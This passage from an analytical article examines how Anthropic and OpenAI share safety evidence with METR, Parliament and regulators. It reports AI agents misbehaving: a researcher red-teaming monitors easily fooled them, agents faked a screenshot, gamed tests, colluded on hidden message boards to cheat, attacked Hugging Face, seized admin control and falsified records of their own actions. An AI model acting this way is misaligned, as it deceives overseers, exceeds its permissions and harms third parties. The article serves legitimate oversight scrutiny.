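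METR did not compare the companies, though comparisons would have been of practical use to customers and legislators. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the companies' monitoring systems as varying in quality but does not identify the worst. Rival companies also lose information they could learn from. Cotra has since argued that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult. Cotra also thinks the published documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy what works.

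METR described one company's monitoring in detail because a METR researcher had spent weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its agents, in a project that an Anthropic employee had initiated separately. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, and called one weakness "a reliable, easy to implement single point of failure". METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the same attack very hard. The other three companies did not have to answer for a test like this. If giving outside researchers more access leads to more public criticism, companies have a reason to limit that access.

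### What the access was worth

In return for the concessions, METR got evidence that it could not have gathered from outside. It could read the internal models' raw written reasoning, and companies told it privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. METR combined these incidents with published cases and its own tests into a set of 44 in which agents overreached, deceived people or both. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished its task. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its own answer so that the result would not look "implausibly tight".

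Information about how the models work mattered even more to the argument. According to METR, none of the four companies' most capable models could reason through many steps without writing them down, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching a complicated plot. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR had to take some of this on trust, and even an honest company can get such a statement wrong, as Anthropic did in its first answer about training pressure in 2025.

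In the same progress report, METR told its supporters that the depth of access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR had an interest in presenting the project well to its funders. But the claim is plausible, because METR's March review had relied partly on public experience with the model, whereas this project let it examine models and monitoring that the public had never seen.

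*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* accepted METR's findings and cited the terms of the assessment as an argument for legislation. The article listed silent exit, the companies' redaction rights and the small number of participants as limitations, and attributed them to voluntary cooperation rather than to METR. It urged Congress to begin by "requiring what METR had to ask for". A commenter on METR's summary thought that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. In September, Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, made a similar complaint about the companies' voluntary disclosures in general, which he called good but "only based on their goodwill".

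Others distrust the evaluators more than the terms. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Defenders reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to judge their models. Even without personal ties, evaluators would still depend on the companies for access.

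A legal duty to take part would remove that dependence. Companies could also no longer drop out unnoticed, since everyone would know which ones the law covered. The duty would improve the answers less, because lawyers would presumably vet compulsory replies at least as carefully as voluntary ones. Cotra would ideally let outside scientists see almost everything that a company's own researchers see, but accepts that this would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and that a more limited system of outside auditing is more likely. Within such a system, Cotra is especially keen on placing evaluators inside the companies, where they can follow up on what they find without justifying every question in advance.

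## Anthropic's research speed and the UK Parliament's request

METR began a placement of roughly that kind on 12 August 2026, when a small team went to work at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Two days later Anthropic published a new risk report, in which it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. METR published its own estimate in November without most of the evidence behind it, and a committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the missing evidence.

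A doubling matters because it is the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) paraphrases the policy's two-part test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI automating research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. METR calls this an early warning threshold. If models help build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner, and outsiders get less time to check one before the next is in use.

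### Two versions of the August report

The report of 14 August covered events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's position that AI assistance had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

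*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private text, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

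The public sentence was not false. Anthropic's best guess was below 2 in both versions, and the company had some reason to write "not yet" because it believed the guess was probably too high. But the public did not learn how close the guess was to 2, or that Anthropic thought it might still be too low.

Commercial secrecy is a weak explanation for this. The phrase "close to 2 and possibly above it" reveals none of the training methods that a competitor could learn from. At most it confirms that automating research is working, which Anthropic had already announced. The difference may have arisen because someone condensed a careful passage into one line. Readers of the public version had no way to tell. A black bar beside the line would not have helped them much, because it would not have shown that the missing text weakened the sentence they could read.

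### How much "below 2" can hide

Some invented numbers show why the missing detail was material. Suppose that the error in an estimate of the speed-up follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. (Neither Anthropic nor METR gave that figure.) If the estimate is *m*, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is

1 − Φ((2 − *m*) / 0.3),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An estimate of 1.97 gives a 46% chance, and an estimate of 1.8 gives 25%. An estimate of 1.5 gives 5%. A company could truthfully describe all three as "below 2".

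Since the 0.3 is made up, it is worth trying other values:

| Estimate | Chance of exceeding 2 if the error is 0.1 | If it is 0.3 | If it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | 38% | 46% | 48% |
| 1.8 | 2% | 25% | 37% |
| 1.5 | Almost none | 5% | 20% |

In the top row, an estimate of 1.97 keeps the chance fairly close to 50% whether the measurement is good or bad, whereas the chance at an estimate of 1.8 depends heavily on how good the measurement is. Anthropic believed its central estimate was too high, which should lower the chance. If the 1.97 were too high by 0.1, for example, the 46% would fall to 33%.

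Someone who wanted an outside review whenever the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold was above 10% would ask for one at 33% but not at 5%. The omitted detail is therefore material, even though it would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

METR reached a similar view from the real evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". So the private evidence changed what a reader should think about the threshold, but not about the risk of catastrophe. In its review of the February edition, METR had already complained that the argument overlooked the danger of research speeding up substantially before AI could automate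 it fully, which had become the main question by August.

Nobody was required to commission this second review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, as thezvi noted at the time. METR reviewed the section because it was already studying research speed inside the company. If METR had not been invited in, the public would probably still have only the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2".

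METR's review came 83 days after the risk report and 113 days after the date the report covered. At twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as seven and a half months used to. Brinsa argues more generally that once models help to build their successors, any oversight has to happen during the delay before disclosure.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic until 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data, and shared its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR called the access "unprecedented".

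Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. METR could question the people who produced the numbers, which is a good way to find a misleading chart, but it was analysing Anthropic's measurements and had few of its own.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Most of the team agreed with the central estimate.

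The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR included and what it assumed about the distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, which are that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.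 These explanations have quite different implications, and the public scores are not enough to tell which is correct.

Unreleased models were important to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April and otherwise carried on at the old pace. He adds that the internal models' scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's recent system cards, to about 1.9. METR dated these models by the day each became available to most employees, which an outsider who counts only product launches does not know.

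The index can also miss the abilities that matter most for research. The August report described an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. thezvi pointed out that it scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The blogger guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not worked on the general skills that the index measures. If so, the index would understate progress in the work that speeds up research.

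METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because coding each one could take up to two days, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research overall may speed up by less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run.

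### The evidence METR could describe but not show

A cautious reader who had only this public record might settle on a factor of 1.5 and say little about the cause. METR went further because it had also seen evidence that was not public. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. In its May report on four companies, METR had been able to give readers a far more reassuring statement.

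The redactions left the public with better evidence of what has already happened than of why it happened or whether it will continue. Readers can examine the benchmark evidence for a doubling, including the versions of the analysis that gave lower answers. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for saying that AI is now the main cause. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, arguably its most alarming finding, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

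METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added notes in the text for important redactions the table did not cover. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, and a regulator could ask for each one. This is an improvement on a general warning that "some information" has been removed. But the table and notes don't show how strongly the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

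How far to rely on that judgment depends partly on how clear the redacted evidence is. One honest reader would be enough if the evidence were a simple measurement, such as a stopwatch reading. But METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure about it, so other competent people might have read it differently. METR's staff did not fully agree among themselves, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

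Cotra's calculation shows what outsiders can do with the published estimate and where they get stuck. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this project or see the unredacted report. Cotra estimates how much faster AI must be making researchers if overall progress has doubled. In Cotra's simple model, progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, labour must rise ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easier discoveries get used up first.

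The squaring makes this result very sensitive to its input. METR's low figure of 1.3 would require methods to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to be about 2.6 times as productive. Its high figure of 3 would require a fivefold improvement in methods and a 25-fold one in labour. A 2.6-fold gain would mean that the company's researchers have a very good tool, while a 25-fold gain would completely change research timetables. Evidence that narrowed METR's range even a little would therefore help forecasters a lot, and Anthropic removed some of the evidence that METR found most useful.

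The reaction to METR's report also suggests that Anthropic had been holding material information. Mowshowitz was surprised by how many people, including METR's own team, were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Some of the information was already public, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, well-informed people changed their minds when an outsider who had seen the internal data vouched for a higher number.

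### Anthropic's defence and its filing with investors

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to critics on X that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". Brinsa takes the quotation from the Associated Press. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it.

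The argument is stronger here than in most cases, because METR was studying what speeds up AI research, and a full account of its evidence would come close to a manual for doing so. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without seeing the text. McCandlish is not a neutral judge either, because he is the company's responsible scaling officer, and the policy names that officer among those who can decide that a public risk report is "significantly redacted".

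In early November, Anthropic also described its research speed to investors, who have their own legal claim to material facts. It wrote in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and the policy together and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

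Part of the disagreement over the date comes from measuring "twice" against different baselines. In August, Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would be without AI. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. These baselines can give different answers for the same facts.

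In METR's central figures, the pace of research doubles from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI is making research 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could therefore truthfully write "not yet by a factor of 2" about a company whose progress had doubled. The policy's baseline, the fastest sustained rate, can also work in Anthropic's favour. METR noted that Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. If the fastest sustained rate had been 25% above METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be a factor of only 1.6 by the policy's.

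Anthropic could have stated the baseline, its central estimate and its rough odds of having passed 2. Unlike details of a training method, this information would not have helped a competitor, and the public could then have followed the argument about whether the threshold had been crossed in July or November.

Anthropic has also changed the policy's wording. It clarified the threshold in April 2026 after readers questioned the language about AI doubling the rate of progress. The version in force for the August report took effect on 8 July, a week before the period covered by the report ended. In August thezvi predicted that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. Anthropic's amended filing counts against that prediction, since the company declared the threshold met when it could have kept arguing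 about baselines.

Crossing the threshold has fairly modest consequences. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap once the threshold is crossed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Outsiders could gain more from the rule on full external review, but it applies only if a model covered by the risk report has crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic based its November statement on future models and the overall trend, it may be able to say that no current model has done so. Whether the rule applies may then depend largely on how Anthropic words its next risk report.

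### The committee asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, the letter gave Anthropic until 4 December to either supply the complete METR report or explain why it had made each redaction.

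White (2026) replied on that day and refused to hand over the full report or the missing passages, saying that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White confirmed that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. White also accepted that withholding the information would make METR's work hard for outsiders to check, and called this a trade-off that the company would continue to assess. The letter cited Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's public call for a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves.

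White did not take up the second option. The letter gave one reason for all the redactions, though METR's table already listed the important evidence that METR could not discuss. Anthropic could have explained what harm publishing each listed item would do, much as it already gives a short reason for each redaction in its risk reports. The committee could then have seen, without learning any trade secrets, whether some items had a much weaker justification than others.

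Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed the request. He acknowledged the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee", and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety. The dispute remained open as of 5 December.

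Byrne's distinction is a good one, because White's stated reason is about what competitors would do with the information, and a committee of MPs is not a competitor. To refuse the second request on the same ground, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak the material or decide to publish it. It could reasonably worry about both, and also that giving a copy to one legislature would bring requests from many others, each adding more people who might lose it. White raised none of these points in the first reply, when the committee had not yet offered confidentiality. White instead stressed Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with technical staff, but did not offer to let the institute examine the evidence on the committee's behalf.

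MPs are also unlikely to improve on METR's estimate by reading the report if METR's own researchers struggled to interpret the evidence after eleven weeks with Anthropic's staff available to help. A committee is better suited to judging whether Anthropic's commercial interest in withholding each item outweighs the public's interest in seeing it. That question is as much political as technical, and so far only Anthropic has answered it.

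### What the committee could compel

Byrne's second letter refers to the committee's responsibility to scrutinise AI developers but invokes no formal power, although the standing orders of the House of Commons allow select committees of this kind to "send for persons, papers and records". Committees normally ask first, as Byrne did, and issue a formal order only if that fails. If the recipient disobeys the order, the committee can report the matter to the whole House, which can find that person or company in contempt.

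A finding of contempt has few practical consequences. The House has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, for refusing to give evidence to a committee. A few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. A company that wants good relations with the British government would still prefer to avoid a public finding of contempt, and the embarrassment would probably matter more to Anthropic than any penalty.

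The power is even weaker against a foreign company, because Parliament cannot enforce an order outside the United Kingdom. Anthropic is an American company, and METR, which also knows what the redacted passages contained, is based in California. The committee could summon White or another employee who is in Britain, but an employee in the London office may never have had the unredacted report and could truthfully say so. When Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2018, its chair could only promise to issue a formal summons the next time he entered the country.

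Later that year, the same committee obtained internal Facebook documents that were physically in London. It ordered Ted Kramer, the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook, to hand over the documents, which he had with him on a business trip. A Californian court had sealed them, but Kramer complied after officials warned him of the possible consequences. The committee published many of the documents in December 2018.

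That episode helps Byrne's case by showing that a foreign company cannot count on keeping documents from Parliament once somebody carries a copy into Britain. But it also gives Anthropic a reason to doubt a promise of confidentiality, since a committee decides for itself whether to publish the evidence it receives, and parliamentary privilege would prevent a British court from stopping it. An evaluator that broke its contract could face a lawsuit, while a committee that changed its mind would face only criticism. Byrne could reduce this worry by agreeing that a few members would read the report under supervision without keeping a copy, though his letter asks for a copy.

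The United States Congress has much firmer authority than the UK Parliament over Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's report but accepted them as necessary to get it published. He still urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had proposed, so that legislators could see the full report and whatever else the company knows.

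## OpenAI's GPT-5 evaluation and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has given METR evidence in two different situations. In August 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, when nothing had gone wrong and OpenAI could decide what to show. A year later, METR investigated an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack.

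### The GPT-5 review

METR found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious danger, either by automating AI research or by letting models copy themselves and run outside human control. The finding depended on test scores and the model's written reasoning, either of which could have misled METR, for example if the model scored low on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that deliberate low scoring was unlikely, and also caught the model cheating many times.

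METR could not test from outside whether training had led GPT-5 to leave incriminating content out of its reasoning, so it gave OpenAI an assurance checklist, a precursor to the one it later sent Anthropic. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the scores and monitoring results were not misleading.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what came out:

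- details and specific language about the checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public post "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

METR could say this honestly because its staff had read everything before the cuts. For readers, who had not, the checklist was probably the most serious loss, because it supported METR's trust in its own tests. A company can confirm an assumption with or without qualifications, and readers had to rely on METR to know which it had done.

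The approval requirement continued after GPT-5. METR repeated the notice in its November 2025 post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and again in METR (2026), on GPT-5.6 Sol, though by then OpenAI was also supplying the model's raw reasoning. METR published the Sol evaluation on 26 June 2026. On the same day, according to OpenAI's later account, agents in an internal test gained administrator access to one of the company's systems. Sol powered only about 5% of the agents in the attack that followed. Nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a perfect evaluation of Sol would not have covered the model used by most of the agents.

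### What OpenAI knew and whom it told

The attack on Hugging Face originated in a cybersecurity test in which many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone found one another on an improvised message board and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it told others |
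|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing public |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents using a message board during a test, and let the test continue | Nothing public |
| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | It told the software's maker about a flaw |
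| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unidentified AI system | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in | It told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | The investigation was at an early stage | It told the public that its models were responsible |
| 28–29 July | Agents had also used a few accounts on other services | It published an update and agreed terms with METR |
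| 5 August | Agents had used message boards since May | It described the boards at a security conference |
| 26 August | It had reconstructed most of the attack | It published its technical report alongside METR's |
| 4–7 September | It had known about activity on a German wiki for weeks, according to people familiar with the matter | It confirmed the activity after outsiders revealed it |

OpenAI was quick to identify itself publicly, doing so within about a day of making the connection, but the public first heard of the message board 39 days after staff had linked one to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the failure to poor internal communication. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. That explains why OpenAI did not warn anyone before the attack,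 but not why its 21 July statement left out the earlier sightings. An investigation one day old might not have found them.

That statement also described how the agents had got into Hugging Face's servers, and then added, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." OpenAI's alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, but a reader would naturally think that the company had detected the attack on Hugging Face. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI made the connection after it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The quoted sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" means only what happened on OpenAI's machines, but it gives OpenAI more credit than the fuller account does.

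Hugging Face's own records made it much harder for OpenAI to keep its account short. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which OpenAI accompanied with seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). A planned evaluation has no second party with its own records, so if OpenAI had left something important out of its answers on GPT-5, nobody outside the company would have had a log to compare them with.

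### The records METR received

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had earlier called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and The Decoder reported METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

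Within those limits, METR's evidence depended on which transcripts OpenAI provided, because METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Each transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more after METR asked for a broader set. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. It also provided 1.2 million entries from the main message board.

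METR used the board to measure how much activity was missing from its transcripts. On its second visit, it took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR found the agents that had written three of them. If the transcripts had contained half of the relevant activity, the chance of finding three or fewer would have been less than 2%. OpenAI then searched more carefully and found six of the fifteen. The chance of finding six or fewer under the same assumption is about 30%, so the small sample could no longer rule out that the transcripts contained half of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some it had missed, it estimated that METR's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

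On 3 August, METR had proposed a broader set of data but offered to proceed without it if METR could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first chose to proceed without it because collecting everything would take much longer. After seeing METR's revised draft, OpenAI changed its mind, invited the team back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI had selected every agent transcript from the test that mentioned the main board during the attack period. METR estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

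METR learned only on its third visit, when it had a larger set of transcripts, that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all apparently in small tests. METR also had more time and better tools by then, so the new transcripts may not fully explain the discovery.

If METR had published its second draft, the redaction statement could have been word for word the same. Even if OpenAI had removed nothing important from the text, most of the relevant activity would still have been missing because METR had never received it. METR would have warned readers about the gap, but it could do so only because it had a second record to check against. An evaluator with only the chosen transcripts might not have suspected that anything was missing.

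A small random sample can therefore be better evidence than a large sample the company chose. Suppose that 7% of all transcripts contain falsified records and a reviewer picks 80 at random. The chance that the reviewer sees no falsified records is 0.93⁸⁰, or about 0.3%. If the company picks the 80, nobody can calculate that chance without knowing how it chose. This matters even if the company is honest. Searching for steps in an intrusion is a sensible way to study it, but will tend to miss agents that were doing something else.

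OpenAI's redactions did less damage, though they were not trivial. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but could not stop METR from describing the scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR paraphrased others, but dropped at least one, about whether a cheating method would work, because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it fairly. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main research model, which readers would want to know when judging whether the same thing could happen again. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

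METR also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. It disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

METR's review had many limits. It could not run the main research model, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. It relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, and saw no sign that they weren't. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it, though METR thought it unlikely that they had done so. The transcripts were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, but some of the attackers had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading. METR did not see OpenAI's technical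 report before publication, so the fact that both reports came out on the same day does not mean METR had verified OpenAI's.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that nobody could have investigated with real independence on OpenAI's terms. That goes a little too far, since METR found a large gap in OpenAI's data and got OpenAI to fill most of it. But OpenAI did so voluntarily, and METR could not make it extend the dates.

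### The German wiki

On 4 September outside researchers revealed that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers. Agents had used it since May to swap advice on cheating and hiding their behaviour. Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Four people told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

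OpenAI defended not reporting the wiki on the grounds that it was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. After confirming the activity, it added that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such things. The claim about earlier disclosure has some merit. On 26 August, OpenAI had written that agents sometimes left notes for one another on external systems. A footnote in METR's report of the same day cited several researchers who said the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Anyone who read both closely would have known about the pattern nine days before the wiki became news, but not about the site itself or that its moderator had spent part of June deleting the agents' pages while agents made backups.

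The July attack also grew out of a message board, which weakens the argument from relevance. A second board on a public website was evidence that the behaviour was not limited to one test. METR could not investigate this because its agreement excluded the question of a wider pattern, which put the wiki outside the scope of its report. The wiki was also outside the scope of OpenAI's report, by OpenAI's own account of what an incident report should include.

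Members of Congress had also more or less asked about the agents' use of the wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the July attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that Ryan said the company refused to answer. OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which enforces reporting deadlines under EU law, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

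The right date for disclosure depends on when OpenAI found out, which it has not said. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that staff had seen it and shut the agents down. If OpenAI knew by 28 July, it should have mentioned the wiki then, because it said in that day's update that it had found no other activity of comparable "severity or scale". That statement could be true and still mislead readers about how often its agents had escaped their limits. Within days of the wiki story, Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported researchers' findings about more than ten further websites. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure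 framework within weeks*.

### California's count of incidents

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents.

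OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including the technical and independent reports and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. This answers the charge of general secrecy better than it answers the specific figures, which he does not dispute in the quoted statement.

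The allegation is unproven, and the gap may have a mundane explanation. Investigators may have counted every escape separately where OpenAI's publications grouped several together, or many of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial. A dated list of all the incidents, stating what each agent reached and who was affected, would largely settle the question without giving attackers anything useful. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and the higher count probably came from that investigation. A coalition of 15 states had publicly demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, and Ryan and Casar had sent their letter, but neither had published such a figure.

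## Disclosure laws in the United States and the European Union

Before any law required it, AI companies published safety evidence because they had promised to. In July 2023, seven of them told the White House they would report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to explain publicly how they managed severe risks, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also agreed to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

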